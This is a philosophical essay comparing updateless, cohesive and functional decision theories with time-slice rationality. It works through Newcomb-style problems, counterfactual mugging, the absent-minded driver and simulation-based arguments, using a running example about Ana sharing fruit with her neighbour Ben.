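In his terms, a decision problem consists of an agent's current credences, her utilities and the acts available to her. A comprehensive strategy is a function that assigns one of the available acts to every decision problem. It is a policy that takes the agent's beliefs, values and options as its input, where Dai's policies take an observation. Its cohesive expected utility is

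CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w).

The sum runs over all possible worlds w. The functions ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities, and ic(w : CS) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she acts in accordance with the strategy. The agent finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act it assigns to the decision problem she faces. If March counts as Ana's starting point, two strategies that differ only over the fruit get the same totals as before, 65 for giving and 50 for keeping.

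Ana still takes the frost into account. As Meacham points out in a footnote, her current credences are part of the decision problem, so they help determine which act the strategy assigns. If her own trees had frozen, she would have faced a different problem and looked up a different entry in the strategy. What she has learned doesn't affect which strategy is best, but it determines which part of the strategy applies. She therefore has to update in the ordinary way to look up the right entry. Dai's agent doesn't conditionalize at all, whereas a cohesive agent can have the same beliefs as anyone else and differ only in how she uses them to choose.

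The two theories are otherwise similar. Both rank whole policies by initial probabilities and then look up an act in the best one. The main difference is in how they read the colon in the formula. In cohesive decision theory it can stand for an ordinary conditional probability or for a causal supposition, so the theory has an evidential and a causal version, each of which is the familiar theory except that it ranks policies without updating. Dai's agent instead considers what would follow if a certain program returned certain outputs, wherever that program runs. In functional decision theory, a later theory, an agent chooses the output of all instances of its decision function. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes this theory as updatelessness combined with an alternative notion of causality, and cohesive decision theory shares only the updatelessness.

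### A rule that depends only on the present

As it stands, the formula refers to the credences and utilities Ana really began with, whether or not she remembers them. Meacham gives another version that avoids this:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) × Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) × u(wⱼ).

Here u stands for her current utilities, and cr(icᵢ) is her current credence that icᵢ was her initial credence function. She evaluates each strategy by every initial credence function she thinks she might have had, then averages the results.

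Suppose that in May Ana cannot remember whether she began by thinking the slopes equally likely to freeze or by assigning Ben's slope a probability of 0.8. She is 60% confident that she began with equal probabilities. Under the 0.8 prior, giving is worth 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74 and keeping is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80.

| Possible starting point | Ana's present credence in it | Giving | Keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
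| Slopes equally likely to freeze | 0.6 | 65 | 50 |
| Ben's slope freezes with probability 0.8 | 0.4 | 74 | 80 |
| Weighted average | | 68.6 | 62 |

So she should give, and this holds as long as her credence in the even starting point is above 2/7, or about 29%.

This calculation doesn't depend on where she actually began. If she started from 0.8, she should keep the fruit according to the historical formula, but still give it according to the present-state formula. Anyone with the same credences, utilities and options as Ana gets the same answer, whatever their past.

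When an agent relies on her present beliefs about the past, new evidence can change her ranking of strategies, which an updateless rule was supposed to prevent. Suppose that before the frost Ana's credence in the even starting point was only 0.35. Giving was then slightly ahead of keeping, by 70.85 to 69.5. If she assumes that her initial opinion was accurate, whichever it was, the news that Ben's slope froze is evidence that she began with the lopsided one. Her credence in the even starting point drops to about 0.25, and keeping moves ahead by 72.4 to 71.7.

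Using current utilities also makes the rule somewhat worse at coordinating an agent's choices over time. The Russian nobleman is a leftist at 20 and a rightist at 60. If 20 is his starting point, then under the historical formula he signs the contract at 20 and sends nothing to the right at 60, because he is still maximising his first utilities. Under the present-state formula, he ranks strategies by leftist values at 20 and rightist values at 60, so he makes both donations and they cancel out. The present-state rule can stop new information from upsetting a plan, but it leaves him free to act on new values, which most people would probably count in its favour.

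### What the initial credences are

Meacham is uncomfortable with taking "initial credences" (ic) literally, because it seems arbitrary to let a person's first credences decide what she should do now when one could just as well pick her last. He prefers to read ic as something like her ur-priors, which objective Bayesians hold are the same for everyone and subjective Bayesians allow to differ between people. He also mentions Dennis Whitcomb's suggestion that ic represents the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

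Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* traces ur-priors back to discussions of belief in the 1950s and counts Hedden among the people who use them. These people agree that a person's credences should equal her ur-prior conditional on her current evidence, but they disagree about what an ur-prior is. Some take it to be the credences she should have without evidence. Others take it to be her actual first credences, her standards for weighing evidence, or any function that plays the right role in relating her credences at different times.

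One of his reasons for considering the rule is that it handles mistakes better than conditionalization. Someone who updates wrongly on one piece of evidence should correct the error when she receives another. If she conditionalizes her mistaken credences on the new evidence, she carries the error forward, but with ur-priors she can apply her standards to all her evidence afresh. The same holds for choices. Suppose Ana misread a weather report in March and became 80% confident that Ben's slope would freeze, though her evidence supported one-half. She keeps the fruit because of that misreading if she ranks strategies by her March credences, but gives it to Ben if she ranks them by the credences her standards supported on the evidence available in March.

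But that ranking still relies on evidence. Ana's one-half depends on what she knows about the slopes, and 65 depends on what she knows about Ben. A true ur-prior leaves out all of this, so it also gives weight to strange possibilities, including neighbours who would help her only if she kept the fruit in exactly her present position. No-mega raised the same difficulty for counterfactual mugging. A defender can say that reasonable standards give such neighbours much less weight than people like Ben, but must then defend those weights as well as the decision rule. The defender could instead rank strategies by a prior that includes everything except the news about the frost, as the earlier calculations did, but would then need a reason to leave out that piece of evidence and not others.

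### Standards for weighing evidence

Time-slice theorists also use priors. One of Hedden's arguments against conditionalization uses a case from Arntzenius. A fair coin determines whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by the sea, the guardians will replace your memory of the journey with a memory of the mountains as you arrive. Suppose you go by the mountains. You are certain of this on the way, and when you arrive you learn nothing new about your route, so conditionalization leaves you certain. But you would have the same memory if you had gone by the sea, so Hedden thinks your credence that you came by the mountains should fall to one-half.

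His own norm, on which your credence in H should be P(H | E), gives this result. In Shangri-La your evidence is an apparent memory of the mountains, which you were sure to have on either route, so

P(mountains | memory) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = ½.

A time-slice theorist who accepts this norm already thinks that standards for weighing evidence apply to Ana in May. These standards contain information that her May credences don't. She is now certain that Ben's slope froze, and she would be certain whether her prior probability of a freeze was 0.5 or 0.8, so nobody could recover the prior from that certainty. But the two priors would lead her to different conclusions if she had other evidence instead, such as only an ambiguous report about the frost.

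Ana could have a prior now in more than one sense. On Hedden's view, P fixes what she ought to believe, even if she has never had those probabilities. But when he discusses what it takes to base a belief on one's evidence, he appeals to present dispositions to have certain credences given certain evidence. Ana could also have a prior in May by having such dispositions. For people who think that several priors are permissible, Hedden sketches an alternative on which it is irrational at any moment to be disposed to abandon one's current credences for others. They too can use present standards as the prior, but they then need to say what happens if those standards change.

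Hedden's prior may not give a single ranking of policies, because he thinks that considerations such as simplicity and explanatory power may have no single correct weighting. If they don't, he says, a rational person's opinion is best represented by a set of probability functions, one for each permissible weighting. Suppose Ana's set includes both starting points from the table. Giving is better on the even one and keeping is better on the lopsided one, so her prior does not determine which policy is best. After she updates, every function in the set gives probability 1 to the frost having hit Ben's slope, and keeping is better on all of them by 100 to 80. An updateless agent ranks policies by the prior, so it still has to resolve the disagreement that Ana's evidence removed.

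### From weighing evidence to ranking acts

Even if P is a single precise prior, it does not follow that Ana should rank her acts by it. Hedden's norm uses P to determine what she should believe given her total evidence. The patient considering treatment uses a prior the same way. She starts with a 10% chance of having the disease, and a positive test raises it to 0.09/0.27, or one-third. She needs the 10% figure to reach one-third, but she can then decide about treatment without consulting it again. The example shows that people can need a prior without using it to rank acts. It does not show that ranking by the prior is wrong, since an updateless agent would make the same choice.

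Ana can compare whole policies even if she updates, so the remaining dispute is whether she should condition that comparison on the frost. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes that updatelessness makes no difference when an agent plays a "twin" version of any normal-form game, such as a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The view that an agent should cooperate with its twin therefore gives no reason, alone, to rank acts by the prior. Any support for ranking them that way has to come from cases in which the agent has observed something.

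Meacham says several people have asked him why an agent should choose acts that seem reasonable by her initial credences and not by her current ones. He replies that this complaint is hard to make compelling. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, the complaint begs the question by assuming the standard theory. If "reasonable" means whatever cohesive decision theory prescribes, then Ana does what is reasonable by her current credences when she gives, because the best strategy takes those credences as part of its input.

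This shows that the complaint does not refute the rule. But the second half of the reply would work for any rule that takes current credences as an input, including a rule of giving away fruit whenever one is certain it is Tuesday. Followers of that rule could also define "reasonable" as what it prescribes. DiGiovanni accuses updateless theorists of begging the question for much the same reason.

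Meacham applies a stricter standard elsewhere in the same paper. Causal decision theorists are often asked why they end up poorer in Newcomb's problem, and they answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. Meacham finds this answer unsatisfying because it shows only that their position is consistent, which will not persuade evidential reasoners. By that standard, his own reply gives someone who updates no reason to stop.

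He argues that we are justified in believing the theory to the extent that it gives intuitively correct prescriptions. He counts Satan's Apple in its favour, since the rule permits Eve to stop in time. He also thinks a decision rule should normally recommend itself, meaning that the strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks highest. Evidential decision theory fails this test when both of Newcomb's boxes are open, because it ranks a strategy of always taking one box above the strategy its followers carry out. Causal decision theory fails it in Satan's Apple.

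Cohesive decision theory passes the test almost by construction, because its followers always do what the highest-ranked strategy prescribes. The standard theories' failures are more informative, because these theories rank their own followers' behaviour below an available alternative. Still, a time-slice theorist can reply, as DiGiovanni did about becoming updateless, that a rule can be better to adopt even if the acts it prescribes are not rational now.

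Intuitions about cases are also mixed. Meacham concedes that the evidential version of his rule counterintuitively recommends taking one box even when you can see into both. He also describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. Suppose an evening there without drinking is worth 10, staying at home is worth 5, and going and drinking is worth −50. If she has an 80% chance of drinking, the expected value of going is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 50 = −38. The rule evaluates strategies as if she were certain to follow them, although it does not require willpower. Its recommendation would be equally bad for the professor who expects to accept an invitation and then never write the article.

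Eve's case also does little to support a purely synchronic argument. It counts against standard decision theory only if her successive choices ought to work out well together, which Hedden would deny. Intuitions about a single choice, such as whether to pay Omega, do not need that diachronic premise, but those are the cases where people's intuitions conflict.

### Whose credences rank the strategies?

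The rule's content is separate from the argument for it, and whether that content conflicts with time-slice rationality depends on which version of the rule Ana uses.

| What Ana ranks strategies by | Synchronicity | Impartiality |
|---|---|---|
| The credences and utilities she actually began with | Conflicts | No conflict with its letter |
| Her present beliefs about her first credences, with her present utilities | Compatible | Conflicts |
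| The evidential standards that apply to her now, with her present utilities | Compatible | Compatible |

If Ana uses her present beliefs about her own first credences, she is like someone who follows Reflection, except that she defers to a past self instead of a future one. Only her present state matters, but her beliefs about her own first credences have an authority that her beliefs about a neighbour's do not. If she uses her present evidential standards, she does not defer to herself at any other time. The reading on which an ur-prior is whatever plays the right diachronic role would be less safe, because facts about her credences at other times could then help determine which function counts as her prior.

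Meacham also extends the rule so that no particular agent's prior is involved. A global comprehensive strategy pairs every possible agent with a comprehensive strategy, and its value is

GCoEU(GCS) = Σᵢ cr(oupᵢ) × Σⱼ oupᵢ(wⱼ : GCS) × u(wⱼ),

where cr(oupᵢ) is the agent's credence that oupᵢ is the objective ur-prior. Each agent performs the act that the best global strategy picks out for her. He offers this as a way to coordinate different agents, by analogy with coordinating one agent's acts at different times. It suits Dai's labelled copies, who can both select "A for copy 1, B for copy 2" whether they count as one person or two.

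The global rule is impartial about evidence, but u still stands for the choosing agent's own utilities. If Ana cares only about her own crop, the global strategy she ranks highest has Ben help her unconditionally while she keeps her fruit. It is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 50 = 75 to her, compared with 65 for the strategy in which they help each other. So under the global rule she should keep the fruit. Ben has no obligation to follow the strategy she picked for him, and since he judges her correctly, he will not help her. She then averages 50. The rule coordinates agents who want the same things, and it coordinates Ana's selves in March and May because they have the same values, whether or not they are the same person.

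## Dependence between decisions as a reason available at a single moment

Ben would have helped Ana only if he expected her to help him, so her reason to help him might lie in the connection between her decision and his opinion of her. By May he has formed that opinion, and nothing she does now can causally affect it. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue that an agent should take such connections into account anyway. If they are right, part of the case for updateless choice may rest on an agent's current beliefs about how the world is arranged, without appeal to her past.

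### Subjunctive dependence

Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe compute 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one display can infer what the other shows. Yudkowsky and Soares say two systems that compute the same function subjunctively depend on that function. A predictor with an accurate model of an agent is like the second calculator. Flaws in the model weaken the connection without removing it.

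Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down a calculator's result would have written something else if the calculator had shown a different result. Correlation alone is not enough. If two calculators both happen to be pink, buying a green one instead would not have changed the colour of the other.

In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Not smoking is evidence of not having the lesion, so a simple evidential reasoner refrains. But the lesion does not come from a model of anyone's decision, so Yudkowsky and Soares think that a rational agent who enjoys smoking will smoke. In Newcomb's problem the prediction does come from a model of the agent's decision, so she takes one box.

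According to functional decision theory, an agent should consider what would happen if her decision function (the procedure that takes her from beliefs and goals to an act) returned each of its possible outputs, and choose the output with the best results. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which outlines a forerunner of this theory, similarly advises choosing as though one controlled the output of an abstract computation.

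### Cooperating with an exact twin

An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1 million if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each wants only money for herself, and both know that they reason the same way.

A causal reasoner defects because defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so they leave with $1,000 each. An agent who follows functional decision theory expects her reasoning to reach the same conclusion in both rooms. She therefore compares the $1 million she gets if both cooperate with the $1,000 she gets if both defect, and she cooperates.

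Some intuitions favor cooperating and others favor defecting. Suppose someone offered the twins a prize for writing down different words. If they were exact copies with the same experiences, neither could win it, however hard she tried to be unpredictable. It then seems odd to defect in the hope that the other will cooperate. But a friend who could see into the other room would tell either twin that defecting would bring her another $1,000. The friend holds the other twin's choice fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 while the correct sum is still 7336.

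The agent's reason for cooperating does not require a shared history with her twin. The twins could have come into existence a minute ago on different planets and still reason alike, just as humans and aliens could discover arithmetic independently. The agent needs only a present belief that they reason alike, so her reason is compatible with Synchronicity. She takes the twin's choice into account because of how the twin reasons, and would do the same for a stranger who reasoned that way, so her reason is also compatible with Impartiality. She has no observation to set aside, so she can update on everything she knows.

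Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same idea to choices at different times. Getting fit is worth $1 million to someone and takes a few dozen visits to the gym, but skipping each visit is worth $1,000 to her. If she reasons causally, she stays at home, because going today won't make her go next week. According to functional decision theory, if next week's decision is relevantly like today's, she should go because she can expect to decide the same way both times, and this reason doesn't require her to stick to an earlier plan.

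Dependence between decisions is a promising substitute for a diachronic norm, but only where the situations are similar enough. By next week the agent will have new memories, so her decision function will have a different input. It can consistently return "go" on one input and "stay at home" on another. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks what an agent may hold fixed about the function's outputs in other problems when she supposes a different output in this one. Without an answer, she cannot use the theory to work out how far today's decision settles next week's.

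Yudkowsky and Soares also give an argument for dependence that needs no premise about how an agent's choices at different times should fit together. It relies on a conflict within her state of mind at a single moment. Death will come for her tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and he has correctly predicted where she will be. Surviving is worth $1 million to her. For $1 she can buy a truly random coin, which would give her an even chance of escaping him. They argue that a causal reasoner declines the coin. She evaluates each city as if Death's location were independent of her choice, so one of them always seems to offer at least an even chance of survival. Yet she believes that she will certainly die without the coin. Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists would not accept that their theory gets such cases wrong.

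### Whether the formula conditions on the observation

Let F(x) be the output of the agent's decision function when she observes x. In simplified notation, functional decision theory prescribes the act a that maximises

E(V | do(F(x) = a)),

where V is utility and "do" means setting a variable to a value, recalculating whatever depends on it, and leaving everything else alone. Causal decision theory instead maximises

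E(V | do(act = a), observation = x).

Functional decision theory intervenes on the output of the decision function instead of the physical act. It also no longer conditions on the observation x, and uses x only to determine which output the agent is choosing. So the published theory combines dependence between decisions with updateless choice, although the twin case supports only dependence.

The combination matters in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the predictor, who is right 99% of the time, puts in the $1 million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. Assume that the agent would take both on finding the million missing. When she sees the million, her sums are

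- take one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- take both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Both sums include outcomes in which the million is missing, though she can see that it is there. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for this case includes the condition that the box is full, but they do not apply it in their calculation. If they did, she would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both boxes.

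They prefer a version in which the agent selects a whole policy, but they set it aside for simplicity because, as far as they can tell, it makes a difference only when several agents are involved, as with Dai's labelled copies.

### Separating dependence from not updating

An agent can recognise subjunctive dependence without giving up updating, and vice versa. To separate the two, suppose each predictor works from a scan made before the agent could adopt any policy, so that no policy she adopts can cause the prediction.

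| How the agent decides | Ordinary Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb, million visible | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal dependence only, with updating | Takes both | Takes both | Refuses |
| Causal dependence only, without updating | Takes both | Takes both | Refuses |
| Subjunctive dependence, with updating | Takes one | Takes both | Refuses |
| Subjunctive dependence, without updating | Takes one | Takes one | Pays |

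Giving up updating changes nothing for the causal agent here. She now counts branches that did not occur, but she thinks her policy makes no difference to the predictions in them. This is why Meacham attributes choosing one box, when both are open, to the evidential version of his cohesive rule and not the causal one.

If an agent still updates, recognising dependence between decisions makes a difference only in the ordinary Newcomb problem. There, she does not know what the opaque box contains, so her decision can still be connected with something she could gain. In counterfactual mugging, after the coin lands tails, the $10,000 prize depends on what she would do, but only in a branch to which she now gives no weight.

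### Time-slice functional decision theory

A reader of DiGiovanni's essay suggested combining subjunctive dependence with updating, under the name time-slice functional decision theory. The reader thinks that when both boxes are open, certainty about their contents "supersedes" the dependence.

Another case from Yudkowsky and Soares shows that simply putting the observation back into the formula would be a mistake. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1 million. An infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. She sends you a letter if and only if either the house has no termites and you will pay her $1,000 on getting the letter, or it has termites and you will not pay. You get the letter. Paying can't affect whether the house has termites, so you should refuse, as both causal and functional decision theory imply.

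But if you maximise E(V | do(F(letter) = a), letter), you will pay $1,000 for good news, as an evidential reasoner would. Given the letter, there are no termites if your function returns "pay", and there are termites if it returns "refuse". A time-slice version needs to update first, treat whatever you have observed as settled, and let unobserved things vary with the output only if they really depend on it. Whether there are termites doesn't depend on the output, so you refuse to pay.

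The case is harder when the box is open and the agent sees the million inside. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that the dependence is still there, since the million would probably be missing if her function returned "take both" on seeing it. She could accept this and still think it irrelevant to her choice, because she knows that the million is there. Her certainty does not remove the dependence, but it leaves open whether she should reason from a supposition that contradicts what she sees.

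Under an intermediate rule, she keeps fixed only the facts that do not depend on her decision. The result of Omega's coin toss does not depend on it, so she refuses to pay after tails. But the contents of the boxes do, so she leaves the $1,000 as long as she remains confident that the predictor judged her correctly. This rule needs a further defence because she must partly set aside what she observes in the Newcomb case, but it shows that someone can take only one transparent box without having any reason to pay Omega.

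An agent who treats the contents as settled can lose money by seeing them. She averages $11,000 if the predictor expects her to look, but would average $990,000 with a blindfold. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 beforehand for a blindfold that the predictor knew about. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a rational agent should never expect new information to leave her worse off, and they use this principle to argue against evidential decision theory. A time-slice theorist can reply that she is paying to control what a later decision-maker will do, much as she might pay to control someone else.

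They also argue, as Soares and Fallenstein did, that an agent should act as she would have precommitted to act. The same reply applies here, but the twin case does not depend on that argument.

### Criticisms of dependence

Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, objects that the theory requires an agent to reason from mathematical falsehoods. If a function returns "cooperate" on some input, it does so necessarily, so the supposition that it returns "defect" is mathematically false. In ordinary mathematical reasoning, anything follows from a falsehood. If the theory's function does not return "take both", then supposing that it does implies that the opaque box is empty and also that it holds $1 million.

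Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions. They assume that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on what, and consider constructing one perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. They add that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from unproved claims, some of which must be false. This makes it plausible that a good account exists.

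Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who would choose a certain act in this problem, which is possible. This might be enough in the twin case, because if she holds fixed that her twin is the same kind of agent, she can still conclude that they will choose alike. So she may still have a reason to cooperate even if the theory's own formulation fails.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends causal decision theory by asking how a prediction could work. In the scenarios he considers feasible today, the predictor relies on statistical patterns and might use a person's age, school grades and place of birth. Neal argues that taking both boxes is then rational, and that one should not cooperate in the usual prisoner's dilemma. He recommends taking one box only if the predictor is near-perfect and simulates the participant's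 thoughts.

Functional decision theory may agree with Neal about the feasible scenarios. A correlation between people's birthplaces and their choices could be merely statistical, like the one between smoking and the lesion. An agent would then have no reason to treat the prediction as depending on her decision, even if it were accurate enough for an evidential reasoner to take one box. Neal's scenarios count against inferring dependence from every correlation, but they have little bearing on the case of exact twins.

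### Criticisms of setting aside what one knows

Schwarz's other main objections concern evidence that the agent already has. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain that nobody will blackmail you again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because the blackmailer would probably have left you alone if you were someone who refuses. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

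In another of Schwarz's cases, you are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, you might well not exist, and you value existing even in misery. So the theory recommends having them. A commenter objected that if every father always follows the theory, the case leads to an impossible regress of fathers. Schwarz replied that he meant the connection to be only probable, which avoids the contradiction.

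Time-slice functional decision theory gives the answers Schwarz wants in both cases. You pay the $1 because you know that the blackmailer has already threatened you, and you remain childless because you know that you exist. You can still cooperate with your twin.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to critics that their agents achieve more utility in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz, like DiGiovanni, holds that whether they do depends on how one measures success. Schwarz would compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. He has argued elsewhere that a disposition to take one box can affect how an agent fares outside Newcomb problems.

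MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, gives the starkest form of the objection with Bomb, the case on which the bomb and glitter example is based. In Bomb, the bomb is in the left box, and the penalty for taking the right box is $100 rather than a home covered in glitter. The predictor again put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box, and she errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. As *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* stresses, you are the last person in the universe, so your choice cannot affect how anyone treats you later.

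Functional decision theory recommends the left box. Let D be the amount of money that would be as bad for you to lose as burning to death. If your function returns "left" on seeing a bomb, your expected loss is D/10²⁴, because the predictor would then almost never put a bomb in the left box. If it returns "right", your expected loss is almost $100. So left is better unless D exceeds about $10²⁶. But you can see the bomb, and MacAskill holds that someone who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the option with the best one.

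A defender can point out that, of a trillion trillion agents disposed to take the left box, only about one will burn, while the others will save $100. With a perfect predictor, none of them would see a bomb. But the others' savings give the one agent who sees the bomb no reason to take the left box unless she has a reason to keep judging her choice by how the others fare. She also cannot dismiss the case as unfair, since the predictor responds only to the choice it expects her to make.

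Yudkowsky and Soares accept the same consequence in a variant of the computer-virus case, where the blackmailer demands $1,000 and the damage would be $1 million. If the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay, refusing costs $900 on average. The agent then refuses even if she knows that the blackmailer has made this mistake and that she is about to lose $1 million.

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* opens its reply to MacAskill with Bomb. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that, given subjunctive dependence, taking one box must be the right answer to Newcomb's problem. Even if that is correct, it does not settle Bomb. An agent can accept that the prediction depended on her decision function, treat the bomb in front of her as fixed, and pay $100 for the other box.

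### What Ana can use in May

Suppose that before leaving, Ben gave Ana a sealed envelope. It contains something worth 30 to her if he judged that she would give him fruit, and nothing otherwise. She knows that his slope froze and that he judges her correctly. If she recognises the dependence between his judgement and her decision, giving is worth 80 + 30 = 110 and keeping is worth 100. She should therefore give him fruit based on her present evidence and values, even if she never made a plan.

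If she opens the envelope first and finds the gift, keeping is worth 130 and giving is still worth 110. An agent who treats observed facts as settled will then keep the fruit. An agent who holds fixed only what does not depend on her decision will still give, because she supposes that the envelope would have been empty if she were going to keep everything.

The original story has no envelope. The only help that depends on Ana's decision is the help she would have received if her own trees had frozen, and the frost did not depend on her decision. Even if she uses the rule that lets the contents of an open envelope vary, she is still comparing 80 with 100. To justify the gift, she needs a reason to give weight to a branch that she knows did not occur, and dependence does not provide one.

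## Uncertainty about one's own position as a substitute for commitment

Ana is sure which branch she is in, but someone who does not know where or when she is may have less right to be sure. So perhaps an agent who updates and counts only what her present act would cause could still do what the best policy prescribes, if she had suitable beliefs about her own position. She would need no commitment or deference to an earlier self.

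### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he comes to one he will not remember whether he has already passed another.

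He cannot plan to pass the first exit and take the second, because any plan has to treat them alike. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance at each exit. If he continues with probability p, the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit. If he made this trip many times, he would come to the first exit every time and to the second on two trips out of three. Piccione and Rubinstein match his beliefs to these frequencies, so the probability that he is at the first exit is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Suppose he uses this belief to choose a new probability q of continuing, which will apply at both exits. Its expected value is

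3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q).

His expected payoff is highest at q = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to q = 2/3. So he seems to have a reason to abandon his plan, although his desires have not changed and he knew in the bar that he would come to an exit.

The driver would revise the new plan too. If he expects to continue with probability 1/3, the probability that he is at the first exit rises to 3/4, and the best probability of continuing, q, becomes 1/2. The only policy he would not revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9. Evaluated from the bar, that policy has an expected payoff of about 1.19, less than the 4/3 from his original plan.

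### Holding the other exit fixed

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the considerations at the planning and action stages differ but are not inconsistent. At an exit, the driver controls only what he does there. He should therefore take as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other one. Piccione and Rubinstein, who discussed the matter with Aumann, set out the sums:

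- exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- continue now: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

Neither act is better, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. A policy is stable if an agent who expects to follow it never finds a better act than the ones it prescribes. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal policy is stable if the agent's beliefs match the frequencies of visits. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) also combines causal reasoning with such beliefs in algorithms for forgetful agents.

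The calculation that gave 1/3 changed the driver's choice at both exits but kept a belief about his position that only the old choice supports. Piccione and Rubinstein similarly point out that standard decision theory treats the state of the world as independent of the agent's act, but whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what he did at the first. They still see some appeal in assuming that he would make the same choice at the other exit as he makes here, much as an agent who recognises subjunctive dependence would assume. On that assumption, he keeps to his plan only if he is sure that he is at the first exit.

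Others attribute the absent-minded driver paradox to the way the problem is modeled. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that decision problems should never put two indistinguishable choice points on a single path. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) separates the story from attempts to formalize it, and argues that the story itself does not conflict with classical decision theory.

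The driver's expected payoff rises from 4/3 to 1.6 when he reaches an exit, even though he always knew he would reach one. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, observe that an absent-minded person's probabilities can change without new information.

The result depends on his beliefs about which exit he is at. Suppose he instead divided the probability of each complete trip equally among the exits he would reach on it. The probability that he is at the first exit would then be 2/3. Exiting would be worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so his plan would no longer be stable.

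Piccione and Rubinstein show that beliefs of this kind can also be exploited. Suppose a fair coin determines whether someone makes a choice once or twice, and she cannot remember an earlier occasion. If she divides the probabilities in this way, she considers the two results of the toss equally likely each time she chooses. She will then accept a bet that pays $1.10 if she is in the one-choice case and costs $1 otherwise. Half the time she gains $1.10, and half the time she accepts the bet twice and loses $2. Unlike the appeal to frequencies, this argument relies on a diachronic premise, as does the betting argument for conditionalization.

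If the driver's beliefs match the frequencies, his reasoning satisfies Synchronicity and Impartiality. He considers what he believes now and what his present act would cause. He doesn't have to be the same person at both exits. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation, due to Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose agents share the same interests and act at different times. Two employees, each stationed at an exit without knowing which one, could reason exactly as he does.

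### Being the prediction

If a predictor works by simulating you, and the simulation is good enough, you may be unable to tell whether you are the person or the simulation. Scott Aaronson and others have suggested that a causal reasoner in Newcomb's problem should take this possibility into account. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer develop the idea in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1 million. If you are the person, it costs you $1,000. With equal credence in each, taking one box is better by

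½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

The same reasoning works for counterfactual mugging. Suppose that Omega tosses the coin and, if it lands heads, simulates you hearing that it landed tails. When Omega asks you for $100, you could be the real agent after tails or the simulation after heads. These situations arise equally often, so you give each a probability of one-half. Paying is then better than refusing by

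½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

which is also what the policy of paying was worth before the toss. An agent that an engineer switched on after the toss could reason in the same way, without ever having had an earlier standpoint.

This assumes that the simulation cares about the real agent. The simulation cannot spend the $10,000, and it may cease to exist as soon as it answers. If it cares only about itself, it gains nothing by paying. Cooper and colleagues assume a single utility function over final outcomes, so the agent wants the same outcome whether she is real or simulated. But a weaker assumption is enough. If you think you are equally likely to be real or simulated, you should pay if, as the simulation, you would value a dollar for the real agent at more than one cent of your own money.

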